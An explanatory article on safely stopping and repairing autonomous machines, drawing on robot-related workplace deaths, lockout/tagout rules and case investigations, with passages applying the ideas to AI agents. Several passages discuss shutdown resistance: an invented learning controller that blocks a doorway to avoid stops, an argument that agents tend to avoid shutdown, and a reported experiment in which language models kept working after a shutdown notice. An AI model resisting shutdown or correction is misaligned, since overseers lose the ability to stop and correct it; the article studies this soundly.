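# Safe maintenance and interruption of autonomous systems that resist or misread intervention

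## Why stopping and repairing a machine is different from running it

Safe interruption means stopping, inspecting, repairing or restarting an autonomous machine without harming anyone. Factories have long had to do this with industrial robots, which load, weld and stack at speed, and which people approach mostly when something needs attention. The same need now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools such as email, code or payment systems. Someone may need to halt or correct an agent partway through a task. Intervention here means any human act meant to stop, inspect, repair, change or restart a system, such as a worker opening a gate to free a jammed part or an engineer cancelling an agent's run.

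*Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), reports 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than normal operation, according to Swedish and Japanese studies cited in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote mainly for its inspectors. The manual gives no accident rates, so it is hard to say how much more dangerous an hour of repair is than an hour of production.

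### What changes when a person steps in

One example is a robot arm that loads a press. The arm lifts a flat metal blank from a conveyor with a magnetic gripper, sets it in the press and withdraws. The press closes on the blank, and the arm takes out the finished part. The controller, the computer that runs the arm, uses a light beam across the loading position to check whether the way is clear. A fence with a door surrounds the installation. During normal production nobody is inside, and the fence is the main thing keeping people safe.

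Then a blank lands crooked and blocks the beam, and the arm halts. A worker opens the door and reaches in to clear the jam, so distance no longer protects them. Their hands are now in the danger zone. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines this as any space in or around machinery where a person can be exposed to a hazard. The arm has stopped at an unusual point in its cycle, perhaps with a blank still in the gripper and the upper half of the press raised. The light beam is of little help because the factory installed it to detect blanks, and it can't distinguish a blank from a sleeve.

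Some faults show up only while the machine has power. When a worker looks for these faults inside the safeguarded space, OSHA advises putting the robot in manual mode, but warns that some of the safeguards that protect people in automatic mode may then be inactive. Manual mode instead limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second and lets it move only while the worker holds a three-position switch, called the enabling device, in its middle position. The arm stops if the worker releases the switch or squeezes it harder.

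Habit and hurry add to the risk. OSHA says the most common problem is over-familiarity, which leads people who know a robot well to put themselves in a hazardous position while programming or repairing it. Even someone who has watched a robot for months may not have seen everything it does, because a complex program can include movements that occur only rarely. An older OSHA directive describes a job that robots created, the corrective maintenance worker, who adjusts speeds, corrects grips and frees jams, and must sometimes work near the robot to do so.

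It can also be hard to tell whether a machine has stopped. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the standard on unexpected start-up, a machine in the past was operating when its parts moved and stopped when they were at rest. Automation made that distinction less reliable. An arm that stands still may have no power, may have registered a fault, or may need only the next workpiece before it moves again. ISO reports a significant number of hazardous events in which machines stopped for diagnosis or correction started up unexpectedly. Some of these starts involve no malfunction, because a movement that surprises the operator can be part of the normal automatic cycle. For this reason, ISO recommends that machinery display its condition where applicable, with indications such as "waiting for material".

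### Stopping, isolating and leaving a machine safe

The arm, the press and the guards and sensors around them form a robot cell, the enclosed area in which an industrial robot works. The guards and sensors keep people out or stop the robot when someone enters. Scanners and light curtains can do the job of a fence, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a trade article on the latest revision of the robot standards. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current international standard for such cells, covers their maintenance as well as their operation.

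An interlock, such as the switch on the cell door, stops a machine or keeps it from starting while a gate or guard is open. In an ABB robot manual, the page *What is safeguarding?* describes a door interlock that stops the robot when the door opens, and closing the door is the only way to resume operation. This leaves a gap, because someone could still be inside the cell when the door closes.

When the worker opens the door in mid-cycle, the interlock triggers a protective stop, which is an orderly stop that a safeguard sets off and that allows a restart afterward. Standards sort stops into categories according to whether and when the motors lose power. ABB's *What is a safety stop or protective stop?* describes a version in which the motors lose power at once and restoring power is enough to recover. Because recovery is so simple, a protective stop suits a brief interruption but is poor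 protection for someone who will be inside for an hour.

A person triggers an emergency stop with one deliberate action, and it overrides the machine's other functions. For example, a colleague who sees a worker's sleeve caught in the gripper hits the red button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), which covers emergency stops, requires the stop to hold until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself start the machine. It also calls for a design that lets people press the button without first weighing the consequences. However, a note in the standard says that an emergency stop does not count as a measure for preventing unexpected start-up. The button ends a danger that has already appeared, but anyone who finds it pressed in can release it and then start the machine.

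Isolation goes further: it physically cuts the machine off from its energy so that no command can start it. ISO divides the procedure into four actions: disconnect every power supply, lock the disconnecting devices where necessary, release or restrain any stored energy, and check that these steps have worked. At the press, the worker opens the main switch, padlocks it, props the raised half of the press on a steel block and tests for remaining power. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US rule, does not count push buttons and selector switches as isolating devices. They are control circuit devices, which signal a machine to stop but leave its energy connected. In lockout/tagout, each worker locks the isolating device in the off position, or tags it, before servicing a machine. OSHA's definition of servicing includes unjamming where the worker may be exposed to an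 unexpected start, so removing a crooked blank can require lockout/tagout.

Full isolation takes time, and a worker who clears a jam twenty times a shift will be tempted to skip it. ISO accepts that manual isolation may be unsuitable for frequent short interventions, and in those cases it requires the designer to build in automatic functions that prevent the machine from starting. One stated purpose is to keep operators from taking dangerous shortcuts because the machinery is awkward to use.

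The worker ultimately needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can be left without causing harm. Turning off the power may not achieve this. If the magnetic gripper is holding a blank overhead, cutting the current drops it. ISO notes that magnetic clamps and brakes may have to keep working through an emergency stop. Its *Safety of machinery* (2000), the earlier edition of the start-up standard, requires a means of bringing hazardous raised or spring-loaded parts to their lowest energy state, or mechanical restraints to secure them. For the arm and press, reaching a safe state might mean emptying the gripper, lowering the arm, blocking the press and locking the switch, in that order. Software can have the same problem. An agent halted halfway through a transfer between two accounts may leave the money withdrawn from one but not deposited in the other.

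All of these measures act on a machine from outside its task, whereas corrigibility, a term from AI research, is a property of the system itself. A corrigible AI system tolerates or assists correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed the original criteria in 2015, and researchers have since given the idea several formal versions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, restates the original criteria, under which the system must also not manipulate or deceive its programmers, must tend to repair safety measures that break, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A corrigible agent that receives a stop command while sending out invoices would stop sending them, report truthfully which had gone out, and leave the stop command working for next time.

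### Four ways an intervention fails

**The controller receives no signal.** Suppose the worker reaches the crooked blank through the opening where the conveyor passes the fence. No switch or beam covers the opening, so the controller doesn't detect the worker and the arm makes its next movement. OSHA describes a similar case in which a worker entered the space of a material-handling robot during automatic operation, and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a post. OSHA lists perimeter guarding that let someone in without triggering a protective stop as one possible cause. A stop button's signal may also fail to reach the arm. Each emergency stop device controls a fixed section of the machinery, called its span of control, so a worker who presses the nearest button may stop the conveyor while the arm keeps moving.

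**The system can receive a signal and misread it.** If oil covers the reflector that returns the light beam, the controller halts the arm as if something were in the way. When a worker wipes the reflector, the beam returns just as it would if an obstacle had been removed, and the arm resumes its path with the worker standing in it. This happened in another of OSHA's cases, where a service company's employee cleaned a photobeam reflector while the robot was in automatic mode, and the robot struck the employee. OSHA's list of possible causes names servicing in automatic mode, insufficient safeguarding and the failure to consider lockout, but no broken part.

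**The machine stops but restarts too soon.** The door interlock works and the arm halts. While the worker is bent over the press, out of sight, a colleague finds the door open, shuts it and pushes the start button. A restart can also come from a control system fault, power returning after a cut or a part moving under gravity, all of which ISO lists as causes of unexpected start-up. In OSHA's example, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand. Lockout would have prevented this, and better electrical design might have, because restoring power should not by itself make a robot move. Where the operator cannot see every danger zone, ISO requires a warning signal and a delay before the start, long enough for people to leave or to prevent it. These measures give much less protection to a worker whose arm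 is inside the press than to one who can get out in time.

**The system acts against the intervention.** This requires a different controller, so suppose the factory replaces the arm's fixed program with software that learns by trial and error and is scored on parts per hour. Output drops to zero whenever the door opens. Over many shifts, the software might learn to rest the arm across the doorway whenever a jam was likely, because shifts in which it did so had fewer stops. It could learn this without anyone instructing it to keep people out. This example is invented, and none of the four accidents in OSHA's manual is of this kind.

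### Misreading and resistance

A system misreads an intervention when it treats it as something else, such as a cleared obstacle or a disturbance, and carries on. It resists an intervention when it acts in a way that makes the intervention less likely to succeed, because the intervention stands in the way of its task. The two can look alike from outside. If a worker tries to push a robot arm aside while its motors have power, an ordinary position controller detects a deviation from the programmed position and drives the motors harder to correct it. This feels like resistance to the worker, but it is misreading, because the controller would respond to a dragging cable in the same way. Some robots have a hand-guided mode, in which the arm moves only as a worker directs it and the same push works as a command.

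One way to tell whether a system misreads intervention or resists it is to imagine that it receives a correct, clear signal that a person is intervening. A system that had only misread the intervention would then stop. With the learning software at the press, the extra signal could make things worse, because a sensor that detected the worker walking towards the door would prompt the software to move the arm across the doorway sooner.

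A system can have a reason to avoid being stopped without wishing to survive, as long as its task continues and stopping would lower its score. Thorstad describes a general argument, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, that staying in operation improves an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people prefer, and that avoiding shutdown could serve one of them and damage another. The objection is sound, and it applies to the press too. Software that loses more points for a blocked door than it gains from extra parts has no reason to block the door. So the argument establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown, but the strength of that incentive depends on the system's other goals.

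The test is harder to run with language models. Thorstad describes an experiment in which several models kept working on a list of problems after a notice that the next request would shut them down. In a follow-up, telling three models how to comply removed the behaviour. That looks like misreading, but a clearer instruction can change both the model's information about the request and the weight the request carries against the original task.

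The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A designer can reduce misreading by improving the signals and the states they lead to. For example, the cell can have a sensor that detects only people, or a maintenance state that continues after the light beam clears and requires a deliberate act by the person who went in before the machine can restart. A designer can reduce resistance by changing the incentive, for instance by excluding the time when the door is open from the parts-per-hour score. This takes care, because a system that gains from being stopped may start to cause stops. The designer can also use a barrier outside the system's reach, such as the padlocked switch, which holds regardless of what the controller has registered or what the score rewards. But a worker tracing an intermittent fault in the light beam needs the beam switched on, so the worker's safety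 depends on signals again during that work.

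## Forty-one robot deaths in the United States, 1992 to 2017

NIOSH's figure of 41 robot-related deaths comes from a single study by one of its researchers, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne searched the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal register of people who die from injuries at work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the register with the states from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. It usually uses at least two documents to confirm that a death was work-related.

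Each record has codes for the industry, the object that caused the injury and the type of event, followed by a few lines of narrative. No code covers only robots. Surgical robots, for example, share a code with many other kinds of medical equipment. Layne therefore searched the narratives for words such as "robot", "cobot" (a robot built to work beside people), "autonomous", "driverless" and "exoskeleton". To catch accounts that describe a robot without using the word, Layne also searched for "lifting arm" in combination with machines that such arms serve, such as die casters and stamp presses. The census removes brand names, so searching for them would not have helped.

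Layne then read each result to confirm that a robot had played a part. A case would count if a robot arm knocked someone into a second machine that caused the death, or if someone fell from a height while maintaining a robot. It would not count if the narrative mentioned robots only as part of the person's usual job. In a second reading, Layne noted the type of robot, whether it was stationary or mobile, whether it hit the worker under its own power, and whether anyone was maintaining it at the time.

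The total is probably too low. Layne notes that searching for "manipulator" or "effector" might have found more cases, and some narratives had too little detail to confirm that a robot was present.

### What the deaths had in common

Thirty-four of the 41 deaths involved stationary robots rather than mobile ones, and in 32 the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. Thirty-two of the deaths were in manufacturing, including 12 at makers of cars and other transport equipment and six at makers of plastics and rubber products. Ohio and Michigan had six deaths each. At least 29 of the victims worked for employers with more than 100 staff. Most of the robots appear to have been traditional industrial machines, which for a long time only large plants could afford.

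Maintenance was under way in 24 of the 41 cases. The narratives for 17 of those cases describe the task, which in 12 of them was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne also describes four deaths that NIOSH or its state partners investigated. The robot still had power in all four, including one in which a worker was clearing debris from a driverless forklift.

The figure of 24 is a minimum, because Layne could count maintenance only where a narrative mentioned it. Counting by injury code would have given a lower number, since the code for people caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning covers only 11 of the 41 deaths.

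Maintenance appears more often in the later years:

| | 1992–2004 | 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 19 | 22 |
| Narrative mentions maintenance | 8 (42%) | 16 (73%) |
| Narrative gives the type of robot | 10 (53%) | 20 (91%) |

This may not mean that maintenance deaths became more common. The Bureau greatly expanded the space for narratives in 2011, and Layne suggests that fuller descriptions could explain the difference. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Every robot has a type, so a narrative that omits it is less complete. In both periods, there were eight mentions of maintenance for every ten of robot type, so better record-keeping could account for the whole increase. This check is rough, because the narratives that name the robot type need not be the ones that mention maintenance.

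The first robot-related death in the United States shows how the wording of a short account can affect how a death is classified. It happened in 1979, before the years Layne searched, so it is not one of the 41. Robert Williams worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where the arm of a one-ton robot that fetched parts from storage struck and killed him. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, the robot was running slowly and Williams reportedly climbed into the rack to get parts by hand. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that Williams had gone in to investigate a malfunction. An analyst who read only the Guinness account might record no maintenance, while one who read only the judge's would record troubleshooting. One source dates the death to 25 January and the other to 26 January.

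Layne adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found Williams for 30 minutes. A jury later ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. The family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near.

### Why a share of deaths is not a rate of risk

Maintenance accounts for at least 59% of the 41 deaths. The census has no count of the hours that people spend near robots, so we can't tell from these figures whether maintaining a robot is more dangerous than running one. Comparing the risks would require dividing the number of deaths in each activity by the time people spend on it.

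Layne's data are equally consistent with maintenance making up 5% or 60% of all the hours people worked near robots. If it made up 5%, then with 24 deaths during maintenance and 17 during other work, an hour of maintenance would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If it made up 60%, an hour of maintenance would be slightly safer than an hour of other work.

The 60% figure is more plausible if only time inside the fence counts as time near the robot. Nobody is inside a fenced cell during normal production, so most of that time is spent on interventions. Most deaths inside the fence would then happen during interventions, even if each intervention carried very little risk.

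A factory can use the share to decide where to add protection, because Layne's study clearly shows the situations in which people die. But it would need more data to judge whether a new procedure has made repairs safer, because deaths also rise and fall with the number of robots and repairs.

The same problem affects the trend over time. The number of deaths barely changed between the two halves of the study, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. This suggests that deaths per robot fell, but the installation figures are global and count new robots rather than robots in use at American plants.

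It is also unclear whether robots differ much from other machines in this respect. Asia Business Daily's *Half of 'Kkiim' Accidents Occur During Repair and Maintenance... Inadequate Protective Measures* describes a study of 272 reports on fatal accidents between 2016 and 2019 in which workers in Korean manufacturing were caught in machinery of any kind. About half of those accidents happened during repair and maintenance. Layne's study covered a different country and a different type of accident, so the gap between half and 59% is weak evidence that robots differ from other machines.

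### Injuries, and deaths since 2017

Studies of injuries have more cases. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) used OSHA's Severe Injury Reports, which employers must file after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. They found 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022. They analysed the report narratives to identify the task under way, what triggered the accident and what contributed to it, using predefined categories and adding others based on the text.

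Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly fractures to the legs and feet. Mobile robots accounted for 30% of these accidents, compared with 17% of the deaths in Layne's study. This could be because the accident reports are more recent, or because a vehicle that runs over a foot seldom kills. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, which is consistent with the number of amputated fingers. A sensor that detects a whole person at the cell door may miss a hand reaching past a guard.

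A much larger set of cases comes from Ohio's state insurer for workplace injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched its claims with a longer list of keywords that included "manipulator" and "effector". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 results, and the team kept 1,076. Most injuries were minor, and about 85% of claims involved seven days or fewer off work. The category is broad enough to include 202 claims in which the robot had no power and 222 for overexertion and similar strains, which can come from lifting robot parts or loading a machine.

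Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think newer safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some companies. The insurer also doesn't cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. This is a serious gap because the deaths in Layne's study were concentrated in large plants. Only one of the 1,076 claims led to death benefits, whereas Layne counted six robot deaths in Ohio over a mostly overlapping period.

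US evidence on deaths after 2017 is thin. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents with the keyword "robot" between January 2019 and February 2024 and marks nine of them as fatal. One of the nine people died of natural causes. Only three of the other eight entries name a robot in their titles, while the rest refer to things such as a die, machine rollers or a rejected concrete board. The list also includes someone who lost a finger while taking a tyre off its rim. The list is the raw result of a keyword search, without the case-by-case reading that Layne did, so eight deaths is only a starting point for a count.

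Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* gives official South Korean figures of 355 people killed or injured by industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, of whom 29 died. That is almost three deaths a year, compared with about 1.6 a year in Layne's study. Without the number of robots or the hours worked near them, the comparison can't show which country's factories are safer.

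Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured operators. They classify 43% of the accidents as occurring during maintenance, 46% during operation and 11% during installation or preparation. The maintenance share is lower than Layne's, but Lee and colleagues count removing foreign matter from a robot without stopping it properly as operation, while Layne counts unjamming as maintenance. Lee and colleagues also say the accidents during operation involved abnormal jobs, such as checking products or dealing with an emergency. Many of these jobs would count as interventions in the sense used here, so the share of accidents during interventions could be well above 43%.

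Analysts could also reasonably class a recent death in Japan as either operation or inspection. The Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, a list of fatal workplace accidents, describes an agency worker who was operating equipment on a welding line in June 2025. The worker leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig, the frame that holds parts in place, to check the equipment. The robot pinned the worker against the jig, and the worker died in January 2026.

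### The Michigan mold setter

Counts like these give little information about how a worker came to be in a robot's path. MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, a report from Michigan's programme for investigating workplace deaths, reconstructs one case almost minute by minute. The victim, a 29-year-old who set up molds at a plastics company, died on 19 January 2001, four months after he started there.

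The machine held a two-part mold shut with up to 1,500 tons of force, injected molten plastic, let it cool and opened the mold. A robot travelled along a frame on top of the machine. When the mold opened, the robot moved over it, lowered its arm, lifted out the finished part and carried it to a conveyor. It then returned to a home position above the machine and waited. A full cycle took about 50 seconds.

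Workers reached the mold through a sliding gate beside an operator platform. The gate had three safety devices: a hydraulic valve, an electrical interlock and a mechanical stop bar. Each kept the mold from closing while the gate was open. Opening the gate also stopped the robot from continuing its cycle. In the molding area, a safety mat prevented a new cycle from starting while anyone stood on it. The company had a written lockout procedure for each machine and had trained the mold setter to use it.

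On the afternoon he died, a colleague reminded him to return some tools he had borrowed. He clocked out and went back to a machine he had set up a few days before, which was now running automatically. MIFACE speculates that he was looking for the tools. A camera recorded him on the operator platform, looking through the closed gate for about 12 seconds. He left as the mold closed. When the camera recorded him again about 20 seconds later, he had climbed onto the purge guard, a part of the machine about 15 feet above the floor, and put his head between the robot and its frame. The robot left its home position to collect the next part and crushed his head against an upright of the frame.

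MIFACE reports no fault in any of the safety devices. Each one responded to someone opening the gate or stepping on the mat, and he did neither. If he had opened the gate to look inside, the robot would have stopped.

The company had added the robot six to eight months earlier without doing a risk assessment. It considered the purge guard side of the machine unsafe and had told employees to stay away from that side while the machine was running. But it had not identified the robot's travel area as a hazard or put a guard around it. No ladder or platform led up there, so the height kept people out unless they had a reason to climb.

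Designers put safeguards such as switches and mats where they expect people to go in, and they base those expectations largely on normal work. Someone looking for a lost tool or the source of a fault may go wherever the view is best. Adding a robot can also create a danger where the original designers had no reason to expect one.

The American robot standard in force at the time, ANSI/RIA R15.06-1999, addressed this by requiring safeguards for the robot's full range of movement rather than for an entrance. During automatic operation, the safeguards had to keep people out of that space or stop the robot while any part of a person's body was inside it. A fence around the robot's travel area or a sensor covering it could have met this requirement. However, the standard was voluntary, and Michigan's workplace safety regulator did not cite the company.

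The company could hardly have been expected to predict that someone would climb 15 feet up a running machine after clocking out. A sensor that covers the robot's whole travel area makes that prediction unnecessary, because it stops the robot however the person got there. Someone still has to decide where the coverage ends, but they can base that on the robot's reach, which is much easier to establish than what people might do.

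Lee and colleagues put more weight on the worker's behaviour, attributing 237 of their 369 accidents directly to unsafe acts such as going into dangerous places. They conclude that risk assessments should consider operators' personal characteristics. The mold setter's death would fit that category, since he went where the company had told people not to go, but it would fit equally well in a category for unguarded robots. A count that gives each accident one direct cause has to leave out one of these factors. MIFACE's first recommendation is to safeguard the robot and the molding area, and the case supports putting this first because the company had already told people to keep out.

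## Deaths while clearing a sensor fault

At the Michigan plastics company, no sensor covered the place where the mold setter put his head. In several other deaths, a sensor had stopped the machine, and the worker went in to deal with whatever had triggered the sensor.

### A driverless forklift in Washington State

On 9 December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died in the warehouse of a water bottling plant in Washington State, where he had worked for about a year. The plant moved its pallets with driverless forklifts, which navigated using lasers and reflectors placed around the warehouse. The main account is Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). The department calls its data preliminary, and the one witness it mentions looked in only after the accident, so part of the sequence is the investigators' reconstruction:

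1. A strip of plastic wrap tore off a pallet and stuck to the forks of a vehicle, where it hung in the field of the obstacle sensor.
2. The vehicle stopped with its forks raised and sounded an alarm.
3. The coordinator went to the vehicle and probably bent or knelt under the forks to reach the plastic. In that position he was outside the sensor's field.
4. He removed the plastic without first triggering an emergency stop.
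5. The sensor no longer detected an obstacle, so the vehicle resumed its task. The forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

A colleague who had heard noises over the radio looked into the warehouse and saw the coordinator slumped over the vehicle. The vehicle then started moving again, and the colleague ran over and triggered the emergency stop. The coordinator had severe chest and jaw injuries and was pronounced dead at a local hospital.

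The manufacturer's manual told workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would have kept the vehicle still until someone reset it. Without that step, the vehicle started moving again as soon as someone pulled the plastic away. The alarm made this more dangerous because it kept sounding until someone came and removed the obstacle. Signs on the vehicle warned workers not to stand beneath the raised forks, but the plastic was beneath them.

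This is a simple case of misreading. The department reports no defect in the sensor, which correctly registered that the plastic was gone, but the vehicle had no information about how that had happened.

The department recommends training, refresher courses and spot checks. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, add that employers should write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures. This advice is for employers, who may be unable to change how a purchased vehicle behaves. But it leaves the automatic restart in place, so a worker's safety still depends on remembering to use the emergency stop every time.

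### Why a "clear" signal misleads

Automatic restart can look reasonable to someone who considers all stops together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driverless forklift stops 1,000 times for obstacles that later disappear. In 950 cases the obstacle goes away by itself, for example because another vehicle drives off, and a person is near the forklift in 1% of them. In the other 50, a worker removes the obstacle by hand, so someone is near the forklift every time.

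| How the obstacle disappears | Stops | Stops with a person near | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | 950 | 9.5 | 1% |
| Removed by hand | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| All stops | 1,000 | 59.5 | about 6% |

When the sensor is clear, the chance that a person is near averages about 6%, but it is much higher for stops that a worker clears by hand. Those stops make up only 5% of the total and account for 84% of the occasions when someone is near. The sensor gives the same signal however the stop is cleared, and a more reliable obstacle sensor with the same field would not help.

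Other information, such as how long a stop lasts, could help to distinguish obstacles that disappear by themselves from those a person removes. Suppose 900 of the 950 obstacles that disappear by themselves do so within ten seconds, while removing one by hand always takes longer. About half of the 100 stops that last more than ten seconds would then have a person nearby. The vehicle could restart automatically after short stops and wait for a manual reset after long ones, which would avoid 900 resets. But this would fail as soon as a worker learned to pull off a strip of plastic in five seconds, which is likely if such strips are a common nuisance.

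Requiring a reset after every stop would avoid this problem, but someone would have to walk over to the vehicle each time, and about 940 of the 1,000 resets would happen with nobody in danger. The manual's rule requires extra work only in the 50 cases where a person removes the obstacle, but people forget or skip it. If they did so one time in ten, the vehicle would restart next to a person five times in every 1,000 stops. Most of those restarts might injure nobody, since a person near the vehicle is not necessarily under its forks. But more obstacles would lead to more of these restarts, and employees at the bottling plant told investigators that strips of plastic frequently set off the alarms.

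### Regina Elsea at Ajin USA

Frequent faults also played a part in the death of Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker at Ajin USA, a Hyundai and Kia parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. The most detailed account is Portside's *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a reprint of Peter Waldman's 2017 report for Bloomberg Businessweek. On 18 June 2016, the assembly line stopped and a computer displayed "Stud Fault" for Robot 23, where bolts often got stuck. Elsea's team called maintenance, but nobody came. A video that OSHA obtained shows her and three co-workers waiting.

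After several minutes Elsea picked up a tool that looked like a screwdriver and went into the screened-off area. The robot started up and crushed her against a steel dashboard frame. Waldman writes that she went in to clear the fault herself, while OSHA says she and three co-workers entered. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, several people were inside the cell and none had followed the lockout procedure.

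None of these accounts establishes what made the robot start. Elsea may have cleared the fault, and the controller could then have resumed its cycle, much as the forklift did. A command from elsewhere would also fit the published facts. Lockout would have protected her in either case.

A co-worker hit the emergency shut-off, but Elsea remained pinned. Nobody there knew how to make the robot release her. The team leader fetched a technician from another part of the plant, but the technician didn't know either. She was still trapped when rescue workers arrived several minutes later and locked out the power. She died the next day. Stopping a machine can leave a person trapped in it, so the people nearby also need to know how to move it off them.

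The Justice Department's account of the preceding 15 minutes suggests that Elsea did what was normal at the plant. Workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did not stop them. Two other times, supervisors went in without lockout themselves. Ajin had a lockout procedure but knew that supervisors had failed to enforce it effectively for at least two years.

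Ajin pleaded guilty to a willful violation of the lockout rule. In September 2020, a federal court fined it $500,000, the statutory maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. The court also imposed three years' probation under a safety plan overseen by an outside auditor. The plan included a full review of the lockout procedures, weekly inspections and a way for employees to report safety concerns anonymously.

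Ajin separately contested OSHA's civil penalties. On 10 February 2023, an administrative law judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears such challenges, upheld most of the violations. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* reports penalties of more than $1.3 million, but Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023) reports $1,072,498, down from the $2,515,737 OSHA had proposed. Either amount is roughly half of the proposed total.

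### How frequent faults wear a procedure down

OSHA blamed production pressure for the death at Ajin. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, said in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* that Hyundai's and Kia's targets often required their suppliers' employees to work six or seven days a week. He had travelled to Korea in 2015 to warn the two carmakers that their production policies were endangering those workers.

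Waldman reports that Elsea's team had a quota of 420 dashboard frames per shift and seldom made more than 350. Elsea worked 12-hour shifts, so the quota allowed about 1 minute 43 seconds per frame, even without breaks. A two-minute lockout would have set the team back by about one frame. Waiting several minutes for maintenance lost more production than that, so a quick lockout by a trained operator might have been faster than going through the usual channels.

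This assumes that operators had the means to lock out the machine. OSHA said Ajin had never given the workers their own safety locks or training in how to use them, which Ajin contested. If OSHA was right, the people who cleared the faults had never been equipped to follow the procedure, so the problem went beyond people no longer following it.

In 1980, before OSHA had a lockout rule, the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed 833 workers in 25 states who had been injured while cleaning, unjamming, repairing or otherwise servicing equipment. According to its report, *Injuries Related to Servicing Equipment* (1981), 78% had not turned the equipment off first. Of those who gave reasons, 35% said that turning it off seemed unnecessary, 35% that the task could not be done with the power off, and 19% that turning it off would slow production or take too long. Workers could give more than one reason.

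The Bureau adds that "could not" often meant the task would have been harder. For example, many workers injured while cleaning rollers said that wiping them as they turned was the most efficient method. So some of the other answers may also reflect pressure to save time. But familiarity seems at least as important. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 84% had done the task before on the same or similar equipment, and 56% did that type of work daily.

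The jobs were also short, and 40% would have taken less than two minutes. Among workers whose equipment had controls designed for padlocking, 86% said a lockout would take two minutes or less, but even that could double the length of a short job.

The survey covers only people who got hurt, so it can't show how often others left the power on without injury. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that entering a cell without lockout injures someone once in 10,000 entries, and that a worker clears ten faults a shift for 250 shifts a year. The worker would make 2,500 entries a year and go four years, on average, between injuries. A plant with 20 such workers would average five injuries a year. Because each worker would notice the time lost to lockout at every entry but rarely get hurt without it, workers could conclude that skipping lockout is safe and make a habit of it, even though the plant's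 records show the opposite.

Supervisors can correct for this because they see more entries than any one worker and can consult the injury records. At Ajin, however, supervisors themselves entered cells without applying locks, and a new employee who watched them would reasonably conclude that the written rule did not apply in practice.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) describes a survey of 840 workplace safety specialists by the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurance. The institute reports that people tamper with the protective devices on more than a quarter of machines, sometimes permanently. It also found a statistically significant link between management's tolerance of frequent tampering and accidents. A plant with awkward, unreliable machines might have more of both, so the link doesn't prove that tolerance causes accidents. The institute advises managers to commit clearly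 against tampering and companies to buy machines that give people little incentive to tamper.

A company that tightens enforcement can easily overlook the incentive. None of the measures the Justice Department lists for Ajin deals with the bolts that kept getting stuck. Inspections can increase the share of entries made with lockout, but if the machine jams less often, workers enter it less often, including when they are tired or in a hurry.

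OSHA made a similar complaint about production pressure after a death in July 2024 at Haier's appliance factory in Decatur, Alabama. A 58-year-old front-line supervisor was fatally injured while trying to service a door molding machine. OSHA found that the company had allowed workers to bypass the machine's safety doors and accused it of putting production schedules and profit first (U.S. Department of Labor, 2025).

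### When a colleague restarts the machine

Of the 833 workers in the Bureau's survey, 180 had switched off the equipment before they were injured. About half of those injuries happened because someone turned it back on, most often a co-worker who didn't know anyone was working on it. Only two of the 833 had tried to lock the equipment out fully. One had locked the wrong power line, and in the other case someone had spliced in a second line beyond the lock. Apparently neither had tested the lockout before starting work.

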